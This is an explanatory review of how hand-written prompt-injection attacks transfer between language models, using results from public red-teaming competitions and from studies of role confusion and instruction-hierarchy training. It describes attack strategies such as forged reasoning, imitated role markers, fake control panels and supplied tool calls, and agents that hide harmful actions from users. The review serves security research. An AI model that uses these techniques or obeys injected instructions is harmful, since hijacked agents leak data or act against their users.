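# Transfer of human-written injection attacks between AI models: what public red-teaming competitions show

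## How an injection attack works and how its transfer is measured

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a large language model. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. The term dates from 2022, and the attack has grown more serious as developers have turned language models into agents, which can call tools to read a mailbox, edit code, operate a website or place an order. An attacker who hijacks an agent can make it send money or delete files, whereas hijacking a chatbot produces bad text.

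Much of the public evidence about this weakness comes from red-teaming competitions, in which people attack a system with its owner's consent to find its faults. Participants write injections by hand against agents built on models from many developers. An injection that hijacks one developer's model often hijacks another's too, which researchers call transfer. An attacker who can test injections on one model may therefore end up with an attack that works on several.

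### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and whatever the agent's tools have returned as a single input. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, traces the hijacking of agents to this mixing of trusted instructions with outside data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a programmer can mark part of a database query as data, and the database engine will then never execute it. A language model, by contrast, only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it.

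Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, put the situation in a formula:

y = M(combine(x_user, d_priv, x_adv))

Here M is the model, y is its output, x_user is the user's request, d_priv is private information such as the contents of a mailbox, and x_adv is the attacker's text. The attacker controls only x_adv, but the model receives it together with x_user and d_priv. Developers train models to tell instructions from data, but current models do so imperfectly.

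In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. Jailbreaks, which aim to get a model past its own safety rules, are direct injections. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text where the agent will read it, such as in an email, a web page or a comment in a code file. The user has done nothing wrong and may never learn of the attack.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates an indirect injection with an email assistant. The user asks the assistant to check for urgent messages, and it calls its mail tool, which returns the messages as text. One concerns a critical deadline. Another, sent by the attacker, looks like marketing but contains an instruction to mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the assistant makes one extra tool call and then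 writes an ordinary-looking summary of the remaining mail. The user sees only the summary and misses the deadline. The attacker needs no password because the assistant already has permission to change the mailbox.

Many injections fail. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, describes a challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts by email to extract a secret from an assistant running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and none succeeded. Calling a model "vulnerable" is therefore not very informative without an attack success rate.

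### The arena

Fixed sets of test attacks soon become outdated because real attackers keep tailoring their methods to the target. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions partly for that reason. The best known take place on the Arena, a website that the security company Gray Swan runs. Participants pick a scenario, which consists of an agent with its tools, a harmless job, and a harmful action to cause. They also pick a model, whose name the site hides, then write an attack and see the response at once. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, held in spring 2025, required participants to write every attack by hand and to keep successful ones private until 30 days after the close. On the main leaderboard, participants could score once per scenario on each model, so anyone with a working attack had a reason to try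 it on other models. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) analysed that contest, which allowed direct and indirect attacks, in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Dziemian and colleagues analysed a later contest that allowed only indirect attacks. To judge success in the later contest, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model also scored the agent's final reply, chiefly on whether it hid the attack from the user. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail Inject* (2025) describes a contest with different rules, in which attackers knew all the defences in advance. Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* now lists 19 competitions.

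### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, so it depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the later contest could try an attack and look at the response before deciding whether to submit it for judgement. Dziemian and colleagues count all these tries, after removing exact duplicates, which gives an overall rate of 3.2%. Dividing the same successes by submissions alone would give 12.8%. Zou and colleagues divide by user sessions, which can each include several messages, so the two papers' percentages are not directly comparable.

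Repeating an attack also changes the measured success rate, because a model may respond differently to the same input on a second run. When CAISI staff attempted each of five hijacking tasks 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

### The transfer matrix

To measure transfer, researchers collect attacks that worked in the contest and replay them, unchanged, on other models. The source model is the one that an attack first broke. The target model is the one that now receives it. For a source i and a target j, the transfer rate is

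T(i, j) = (attacks from i that succeed on j) ÷ (attacks from i replayed on j)

A transfer matrix is a table of these rates, with source models as rows and target models as columns.

In a hypothetical contest with three models, A, B and C, participants make 2,000 attempts on each. They break A 10 times, B 40 times and C 150 times, so the attack success rates are 0.5%, 2% and 7.5%. The organisers then replay each of the 200 successful attacks once on every model, including the one it originally broke.

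| Source model | Attacks | Succeed on A | Succeed on B | Succeed on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 (60%) | 7 (70%) | 8 (80%) |
| B | 40 | 4 (10%) | 24 (60%) | 28 (70%) |
| C | 150 | 3 (2%) | 30 (20%) | 90 (60%) |

Each row shows how one set of attacks does against different targets, and each column shows how attacks from different origins do against one target. Row A contains the few attacks that got through the hardest model, and most of them work everywhere. Row C contains many more attacks, but almost none of them work against A. In column A, few attacks succeed unless someone wrote them against A. Transfer therefore depends on direction. T(A, C) is 80% and T(C, A) is 2%, a difference that a single figure for "transfer between A and C" would hide.

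Low values in a model's column show only that it resists attacks people developed on other models. Apart from the diagonal, the matrix contains no attacks that anyone tuned to the target. An adaptive attack, which its author revises in response to the target's behavior, may succeed far more often.

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows how often attacks succeed when rerun on the model they first broke. These rates fall below 100% partly because a model's output varies between runs and partly because of selection. A participant who repeats an attack with a one-in-five chance of working will probably succeed within five tries, and only the success enters the collection. Dziemian and colleagues found that many attacks failed when rerun on their own source model, though they replayed each attack only once per model. The diagonal is the baseline for the rest of the row. C's attacks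 succeed on B 20% of the time, which should be compared with their 60% success rate on C itself rather than with 100%. Other cells in a row can exceed the diagonal. B's attacks succeed more often on C than on B because C is the weaker model.

Transfer rates are imprecise in rows with few attacks. In row A, one more or one fewer successful attack changes a cell by ten percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for 7 successes out of 10 is roughly 40% to 89%. Strong models have small rows because few attacks break them.

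Researchers often reduce the matrix to a single number, which can double or halve depending on how they calculate it. In the example, the six cells off the diagonal contain 80 successes in 400 replays, a pooled transfer rate of 20%, but the plain average of the six percentages is 42%. The pooled rate mostly describes attacks collected from C, which supplied 150 of the 200 attacks and hence 300 of the 400 replays. It estimates how often an attack drawn at random from the collection will transfer, not how well attacks from a typical model transfer. Real collections are also uneven. Dziemian and colleagues took at most nine attacks per model and scenario, and still ended up with 344 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 from Claude Opus 4.5.

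Two further choices affect the pooled rate for a single target. The first is whether to count the target's own attacks, as Dziemian and colleagues do. C's pooled rate is 63% (126 of 200) with them and 72% (36 of 50) without them. The second is which attacks to replay. The replayed attacks had all worked at least once somewhere. Model A's pooled rate is 6.5% on these attacks, compared with 0.5% in the contest, even though the model did not become weaker in between.

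Some matrices instead come from running the same attacks on every model. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on a fixed set of 630 combinations of task and injection. It defines transferability as the fraction of tasks hijacked on a source model that are also hijacked on the target. Any two models have the same number of shared failures in both directions, so the model with fewer failures must have the higher transfer rate to the other. GPT-5 failed on 80 combinations and DeepSeek-R1 on 273, and the published percentages imply that they shared 71. The transfer rate is 89% from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1 and 26% in the other direction. It is more informative to compare a transfer rate with the target's overall failure rate. DeepSeek-R1 failed on 43% of all combinations but on 89% of those that GPT-5 also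 failed on. In a competition matrix, the arithmetic does not force the asymmetry, because participants searched for attacks on each model separately.

### Replayed texts, adapted templates and shared strategies

All the rates above are for replay, in which the text and scenario stay fixed and only the model changes. In the email example, the attacker would send the same marketing message to an assistant built on another developer's model. People also use "transfer" in two looser senses.

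An attacker might change a few words of that message to make a calendar assistant cancel an appointment. A text that works across several scenarios and models with such small edits is a universal template. Both competition papers looked for templates by converting successful attacks into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts are similar. They then linked attacks whose similarity passed a threshold (0.9 for Zou and colleagues, 0.8 for Dziemian and colleagues, on a scale where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction). The resulting clusters show where a template has worked but not how often it failed, because they include only successful attacks. A template's reach also depends partly on how persistently its author tried it on other models.

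Reuse of a strategy, such as posing as an authority or forging a passage of the model's own reasoning, is looser still, because two attacks can share a strategy without sharing a sentence. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the attacks and condense the labels into a list, then checked the list by hand and settled on 27 strategies. About four apply to each attempt. A strategy that works on two models is much weaker evidence of a shared flaw than a single text that breaks both. The difference matters to defenders because a filter that recognises a known text will stop its replay, but, as David C warns of such blocklists, an attacker can always find another wording.

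## What the competitions found

The evidence that hand-written attacks can transfer goes back to two public contests in 2023. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023) describes one in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts against OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT and Google's FLAN-T5. All the attacks were direct. Participants typed into small applications, such as a translator, and tried to make the model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. The organisers then reran a sample of successful prompts on the same three models and on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Prompts worked across models, "though not consistently". Those that had succeeded against GPT-3 worked on GPT-4 more often than those that had succeeded against ChatGPT, perhaps because OpenAI had prepared GPT-4 for attacks it knew from ChatGPT. The prompts that had succeeded against ChatGPT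 did poorly even when rerun on ChatGPT, which OpenAI had updated in the meantime. FLAN-T5 had not changed, and about 90% of the prompts that had succeeded against it worked again.

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) collected 126,808 attacks from an online game in which each player protected a pretend bank account with a prompt and tried to break into other players' accounts. The game ran only on GPT-3.5 Turbo. To compare models, the researchers paired attacks with defences and kept 775 pairings in which the attack fooled at least two of three models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude Instant 1.2 and Google's PaLM 2). This filter favours attacks that transfer. On models not used in the filter, the attacks succeeded 16% of the time against GPT-4, 47% against Claude 2.0 and 50% against Llama 2 70B. Claude 2.0 and Llama 2 70B also rejected about half of the correct access codes,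 so some of their resistance was over-refusal. The researchers then adapted three attacks to request a joke that ChatGPT, Claude and Bard normally refused to tell. One worked reliably on all three chatbots, and the other two did no better than irrelevant text.

### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

The first large transfer study on agents came from the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models from developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Amazon, xAI and Meta. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model in each of the 44 scenarios. The scenarios asked participants to make an agent leak confidential information, pursue a forbidden goal, produce prohibited content or take a prohibited action. In one, participants had to get a medical clerk agent to reveal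 another patient's records. In another, they had to get a calendar assistant to delete a year of appointments after it read a doctored event listing.

Indirect attacks succeeded far more often than direct ones in the contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports success rates of 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones, or 36.8% and 4.2% where the goal was a prohibited action. The leaderboard that Gray Swan (2025) published after the contest shows much lower rates. It divides successes by chats, which gives an overall rate of 3.5% and a range from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The leaderboard is the better guide to which models were strong or weak. The published transfer results do not separate direct from indirect attacks, so they cannot show whether one kind transfers better.

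For the transfer tests, the organisers first ran a stricter automatic judge over the successful attacks, because some had met a scenario's criteria only on a technicality. One participant had passed a test for French output by having the agent repeat a single French word that looks English. The organisers then took up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 4,700. The maximum was 4,840 (22 models × 44 scenarios × 5 attacks), so nearly every combination had five. Strong and weak models are therefore almost equally represented, with at most 220 attacks from each model.

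The organisers ran the collection on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. When an attack took several turns, they kept the conversation up to the agent's final run of replies and tool results and let the target model continue from there. The target could receive the source model's earlier replies as if they were its own, so the replay sometimes tested a whole conversation and not just the attacker's words. OpenAI's o4-mini judged the results.

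With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models broke them in nearly all. These figures do not mean that most attacks transfer. If each attack works with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attacks works is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attack has a 15% chance of success, ten attacks have an 80% chance of at least one success. At 30% per attack, the chance rises to 97%. This calculation assumes that attacks succeed or fail independently, which is unrealistic when some scenarios are harder than others. Even so, it explains how a model can fail in almost every scenario while resisting most individual attacks.

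### The 2025 heat map

The organisers published a transfer matrix, a heat map of the rates for pairs of models. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, it covers twelve source and twelve target models. The highest rates lie on the diagonal, where the target is the model the attacks first broke. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* identifies three patterns away from the diagonal.

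Attacks that had broken robust models tended to work on many other models. The rows for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 stand out. Both were among the stronger models in the contest, with attack success rates of 1.61% and 2.50%. The o3 row needs some caution because Gray Swan added o3 towards the end, and participants had only 13,958 chats with it, compared with about 119,000 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By then, many participants must have had attacks that worked on other models. Some of the attacks in o3's row may therefore have broken another model first, which would help explain why they transfer.

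Attacks transferred well between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The models in each pair come from the same developer, but they also had similar attack success rates in the contest (1.85% and 1.61% for the Claude models, 2.41% and 2.58% for the GPT models). The high transfer rates could therefore come from a weakness specific to the model family or simply from a similar level of resistance.

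The third pattern is that some models were vulnerable to attacks from almost any source. The clearest examples were o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, whose attack success rates in the contest were 4.23% and 6.49%. The heat map is lopsided because attacks transfer more readily from strong models to weak ones than the reverse.

In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025), the paper's lead author, summarised the results as "15 to 50% transfer, depending on the model", but did not specify whether "the model" meant the source or the target. Either way, a typical attack from this contest failed on other models at least as often as it succeeded.

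### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's next large contest on agents, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, ran for three weeks in late 2025, and the results came out in March 2026. It allowed only indirect attacks. The 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools such as email or shopping services, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. Most models attracted 130 to 160 attackers, so large differences in attention are unlikely to explain the differences in success.

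Participants had advantages a real attacker would usually lack. They could see the conversation up to the point of the injection, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. But they controlled only one passage of text and had to succeed within a single agent turn. Dziemian and colleagues also asked developers to switch off any filters that normally screen a model's inputs and outputs, and ran most models without their reasoning step. The results therefore describe the models without the protections a finished product might add.

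In 34 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then wrote a reply that gave the user no hint of it. A language model checked the reply. In the other seven scenarios, the harmful action alone was enough.

Requiring the agent's reply to hide the harmful action from the user lowers the success rates considerably. Participants got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed this check in about 53% of those cases, for a success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the check in only 24% of such cases and had a success rate of 0.5%, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. The attack success rate was therefore 17 times as high for Gemini 2.5 Pro as for Opus 4.5, but Gemini took the harmful action only about eight times as often. The same rule applies to replayed attacks, so a transfer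 counts as a failure if the agent sends money to the attacker and then tells the user. Transfer rates from this contest thus understate how often the harmful action itself carries over.

Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on the 13 contest models and two others, Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 without the reasoning step. Four of the 15 models could not read images, so they received only the 2,449 attacks that did not involve a screen. The replays covered all 41 scenarios, including four pilot-round scenarios that the published contest success rates exclude.

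The collection is much less balanced across models than the one from 2025. Participants often found fewer than the permitted nine attacks for a strong model in a given scenario, and sometimes found none. As a result, more than half of the attacks target five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and Nova 2 Lite, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, and DeepSeek V3.1), while 23% target the five Claude and GPT models. Any rate calculated over the whole collection therefore mainly describes attacks on the weaker models.

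### Results by target model

Each percentage below is the share of all replayed attacks that succeeded against a target, including attacks that had first succeeded against that target. The seven models span the full range of results.

| Target model | Developer | Replayed attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Alibaba | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Amazon | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 45% |
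| Kimi K2, without reasoning | Moonshot | 35% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.5% |

The Claude models were the most resistant as a group, followed by xAI's Grok 4 and the GPT models. Amazon's Nova models and the open-weight models, which anyone can download, were generally less resistant.

All these rates are well above the contest rates, as expected for a collection of attacks that had already succeeded. The rate rose from 0.5% to 2.5% for Opus 4.5, from 4.8% to 30% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and from 8.5% to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Replay raised the three rates by similar factors, between five and a little over six, and the order of the models stayed much the same.

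The main exception is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had by far the worst record in the contest but did better than Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier in the replays. Its contest rate was high in large part because 16.2% of attempts succeeded in scenarios where an agent operates a screen, compared with 8.9% in its tool scenarios. The replay collection includes at most nine attacks from any model in any scenario, so a few very easy scenarios could not dominate it in the same way, which may explain some of the change.

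Gemini 3 Pro's attack success rate of 16% is a large improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45%. Probably little of that difference arises because 344 of the attacks had first succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro. If between 50% and 70% of those 344 worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, leaving them out would lower its rate only to between 41% and 44%. A more serious limitation is that nobody had written attacks specifically for Gemini 3 Pro, and a contest against it could find many more that work. The difference between the two versions of Kimi K2 suggests that reasoning helped a little, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

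### Results by source model

The rows of the matrix differ even more than the columns.

| Attacks that first broke | Number | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | more than 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | more than 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

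Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to break, and the few attacks that broke it worked on every other model at least 44% of the time. Six times as many attacks broke Qwen3 VL, and these were fairly successful against other weak models. Their success rate rounds to 0% against Opus 4.5, which means at most one success, and to 1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, which means two to four. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 of them, about a third of the attacks that broke Qwen3 VL, because those 95 had worked on none of the models whose weights are private.

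Against almost any target model, attacks succeed more often when they come from a more robust source model, even among the Claude models, the GPT models and Grok 4. CAISI, which contributed to the analysis, noted that attacks on robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, "but not the other way around".

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), Gray Swan's own account of the contest, concludes that an attacker who breaks the most robust model can probably break everything. The matrix supports a weaker claim, because it gives the share of the 44 attacks that worked on each model separately and does not show how many worked on all the others. An attacker with only one of these attacks would still fail on some targets much of the time, though one with all 44 could try them in turn and would have a far better chance.

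The row for Opus 4.5 is also the least certain in the matrix. With 44 attacks, sampling error alone is about 12 to 15 percentage points in either direction. The attacks also come from at most 17 of the contest's 41 scenarios, because participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios outside the pilot round, and the pilot had only four. Every model may be easier to hijack in those scenarios, in which case the row's high rates partly reflect the scenarios rather than the attacks. Comparing rows within the same scenarios would settle this, but the published matrix pools the scenarios.

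An attack's strategy made less difference than its source model, at least among the leading strategies. The three that did best in the replays, each succeeding about 30% of the time, were supplying a ready-made tool call, imitating the markers that separate parts of a model's input, and forging earlier turns of the conversation. Forged reasoning had the highest success rate in the contest (4.3%) but ranked below these three in the replays, at 27%, possibly because models format their reasoning differently. These averages, too, mostly describe attacks that came from weaker models.

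### Reruns on the source model

Many attacks failed when rerun on their source model, but failures were no more common for the strongest models. At least half of the attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again, about the same share as for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL.

Participants succeeded in roughly 60 of about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5. At least half of the 44 attacks worked on a second run, so most of them must have had a good chance of working all along. Without the second run, the few successes in the small rows could have been lucky hits that would hardly ever repeat.

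Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked almost as often on other models as when rerun on Opus 4.5. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL were similarly reliable when rerun on Qwen3 VL, but almost none worked on Opus 4.5. Chance variation between runs cannot explain that failure.

### How often attacks transfer in each direction

Injection attacks often transfer between models, but only in some directions. An attack that works on a strong model has a good chance of working on a weaker one. Transfer between weak models is also common, as the 25% to 64% transfer rates for Qwen3 VL attacks show. Transfer among the stronger models is less consistent. For instance, attacks on GPT-5 worked more than 10% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but no more than 5% of the time on Opus 4.5. Attacks rarely transfer from the weakest models to the strongest.

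The 2025 results look less extreme. If the lowest figure in Zou's range describes a target model, about 15% of attacks written for other models succeeded against even the most resistant model in that study. The highest success rate on the 2025 leaderboard was also only about four times the lowest, compared with 17 times in the later contest.

Even the 2.5% in the column results overstates upward transfer to Opus 4.5. That is about 67 successful replays out of 2,679. At least 22 of them were attacks that had already broken Opus 4.5, and at least 16 more had broken Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the same developer. That leaves no more than 29 successes among the 2,485 attacks that had broken the other eleven models, or about one in 85.

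## The view that models share a weakness

The same attacks may work on models from different developers because the models share a weakness. Developers use similar training methods on similar text, so a weakness that training creates in one model is likely to appear in others. An attack that exploits such a weakness in one model should also work on any other model that has it.

Both competition papers lean towards this explanation. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* takes the high rates in its heat map as a sign of "underlying shared vulnerabilities" and warns of correlated failure, in which two models fail on the same input more often than their separate failure rates would predict. Dziemian and colleagues attribute the weakness to instruction following. They suggest that an attack has to exploit something fundamental to get past strong safety training, which would explain why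 attacks that succeed against the most robust models also work on many others. CAISI says more cautiously that some attacks transfer "potentially by exploiting shared underlying weaknesses" in how models follow instructions.

### Universal templates

The most direct evidence for a shared flaw is a single text that works in many places. Dziemian and colleagues looked for such texts by clustering the embeddings of successful attacks. The similarity of two attacks with embeddings a and b, each a list of 768 numbers, is the cosine of the angle between them:

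similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

Every pair of attacks above the 0.8 threshold has a link, and two attacks belong to the same cluster if a chain of links joins them. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three are in the same cluster, even if A and C are not similar enough to be linked directly. Five clusters covered at least three scenarios each.

| Template, in general terms | Attacks | Scenarios | Models | Mean similarity |
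|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated environment with a fake control panel | 63 | 21 | 9 | 0.92 |
| Formal document that claims to replace the agent's rules | 11 | 8 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Rules made prominent with lines and symbols | 18 | 7 | 6 | 0.83 |
| Invented settings for the agent's ethics | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Harmless opening followed by commands | 19 | 3 | 9 | 0.85 |

The 63 attacks in the largest cluster worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. Their mean similarity is far above the threshold, so they are close variants of one text. Because no type of agent had more than 18 scenarios, the template must have worked on at least two types. The template describes the agent's situation as a simulation and supplies a fake control panel. Agents treated the instructions in the panel as if they had special authority. Successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply at about the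 time participants discovered such templates.

The 2025 analysis was stricter. It used the higher threshold, covered only single-turn attacks, and linked two attacks only if they came from different scenarios. One template it describes, which has a slot for the harmful request, succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on both Cohere's Command R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Unlike the cluster counts, these percentages take failures into account. But three of the five models are Google's, and Llama 3.3 70B had the highest attack success rate in the contest, so the template's results provide little evidence about robust models.

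Universal templates are also rare. The five clusters from the later contest contain 117 attacks, less than 5% of the replayed collection. The 2025 paper likewise describes most attacks as tailored to one model and one scenario. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest cluster, and this persistence helps explain why the template reached so many models, but not why nine models failed against it. Those failures are good evidence that models from different developers share some weaknesses, though they do not show that shared weaknesses cause most transfer.

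### Instruction tuning

If nine models fail on nearly the same text, they presumably have something in common that causes the failure. Researchers have proposed several training practices as the cause. Experiments have tested two of them by changing the practice and measuring whether models then failed on the same attacks. Changing the pretraining data made little difference. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, increased transfer. Both experiments used jailbreaks on open-weight models, not injections against agents. The other proposed causes are instruction tuning, the way models learn role markers, and training on an instruction hierarchy. There is evidence that these create weaknesses, but their role in transfer is conjecture.

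Instruction tuning turns a model that continues text into one that does what it is asked. Developers fine-tune the model on instructions paired with good responses, then reward the responses that human or automated judges prefer. Most of this training rewards compliance. An instruction inside an email can look much like the instructions the model learned to follow, so the model may follow it too.

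Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, looked for the internal signal behind this behavior in five open-weight models from different developers. He gave each model pairs of inputs that differed only in whether the model then followed an injected instruction. He took the difference between the model's average internal activations in the two cases as a direction, a pattern of activity that can be added or subtracted. Subtracting it while the model processed tool results cut attack success from 21–100% to 0–17%, depending on the model and test. Adding it made four of the models more likely to follow injections; the fifth already followed all of them.

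All five models therefore have a signal that affects whether they obey injected text. But Russinovich had to find the direction separately for each model, and he did not compare models with and without instruction tuning. He mentions an earlier defence, Jatmo, which produces single-task models without general instruction tuning, so that there is "nothing to hijack". That suggests instruction tuning is part of the reason injections work at all. But it does little to explain which injections transfer, since every model in the competitions was instruction-tuned.

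### Role markers and role confusion

An agent's software marks each part of the model's input as coming from the operator, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. These markers are supposed to determine how much authority a passage has. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models infer the source of a passage largely from how it sounds. The authors call this role confusion. An attacker cannot change the genuine markers but can easily imitate a style.

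In one experiment, an agent had to summarise a webpage that contained an instruction to upload a secret file. The plain instruction succeeded 26% of the time on one model and at most 2% of the time on the others. When the researchers added a forged passage in the style of the model's own reasoning, success rose to between 56% and 70%. In a separate test with harmful requests in a chat, absurd justifications, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt, did about as well as plausible ones (60% and 63%). Style mattered more, since rewriting the forged reasoning in a neutral style, with the same argument, reduced success from 61% to 10%.

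Ye and colleagues then wrapped identical web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the marker from the model's internal activations. Because the text was identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers next took messages written by real users and marked them as tool output. In four models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Alibaba, the probes still gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text. Across 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent, the success rate rose with this probability, from 2% for the injections rated least like user text to 70% for those rated most like it.

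Role confusion would explain why one text can hijack models that use different markers, since the attacker imitates a style that all of them associate with authority. Forged reasoning, the top-ranked strategy in the later contest, has spread in this way. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker at OpenAI that discovered the technique without human examples, and reports that the technique worked reliably on a wide range of models. Competition participants were already using a version of it in spring 2025.

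Other attacks forge the markers themselves. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested this on two sets of agent tasks. Using the target model's marker format raised the average success rate from 5% to 32% on one set and from 15% to 46% on the other. The researchers then tried each format on other models, including three whose formats are secret. The table gives some results for the second set of tasks.

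| Target model | Plain injection | Target's own markers | Markers from Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.6% | secret | 31.7% |
| Grok-3 | 2.3% | secret | 29.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4% | secret | 27.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 15.6% | 67.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1% | 79.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.2% | 14.1% | 0.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 57.2% | 0.2% |

Markers from Alibaba's Qwen-3 worked well on Kimi K2 and the three closed models, but made attacks on Llama 4 less successful. In general, markers from another model worked better the more closely they resembled the target's own. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, was highly vulnerable to forged markers, but only in its own format. An attack on a weakness that two models share therefore transfers only if the same wording triggers it in both.

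The evidence on role confusion is also limited. All six models that Ye and colleagues attacked with forged reasoning were OpenAI's. Russinovich repeated their measurements on two models, and the results differed. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the internal signal that separates user text from tool text predicted whether an attack would succeed, and changing the signal changed the success rate. On a version of Qwen3-30B, the signal didn't predict success, and changing it didn't change the success rate. Ye and colleagues had found role confusion in a Qwen3-30B model too, so confusing roles and obeying injections may be separate problems in some models. Role confusion is therefore a well-supported cause of hijacking in certain models, but it is not yet known to be a cause in all the competition models.

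### Training on an instruction hierarchy

Developers try to strengthen role boundaries by training models on an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's instructions outrank the user's and tool output has no authority. If several developers train their models on similar examples, the models might learn the same mistakes.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, studied what models learn from such training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on OpenAI's hierarchy and gave it an instruction to ignore its restrictions. When the instruction appeared in the user's message, the model should have refused, and it did so 99.8% of the time, compared with 100% before the fine-tuning. When the same instruction came from the operator, the model should have obeyed, but it refused 99.2% of the time, up from 74%. The training seems to have taught the model to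 recognise a suspicious phrase and to give less weight to who had written it.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks. In each, the operator set a task, and the user's message could be read either as material for that task or as a new instruction. The model learned to treat the message as material, but partly through shortcuts. It learned to treat certain kinds of task as instructions, so its answers barely changed when the researchers swapped the operator's and user's messages. It also learned to obey whatever came first. In one test, inserting a bland sentence before the operator's main instruction reduced accuracy from 100% to below 50%. Wang and colleagues attribute such shortcuts to the input format, which they say distinguishes the roles so weakly that a model learns to rely on other patterns in its training examples.

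Because the researchers controlled the training data, the experiment is good evidence that role training can produce exploitable shortcuts. It did not measure transfer, so it does not show whether different developers' models learn the same shortcuts. They may not, because a shortcut depends on the details of the training examples, which may differ between companies.

### Overlapping web data

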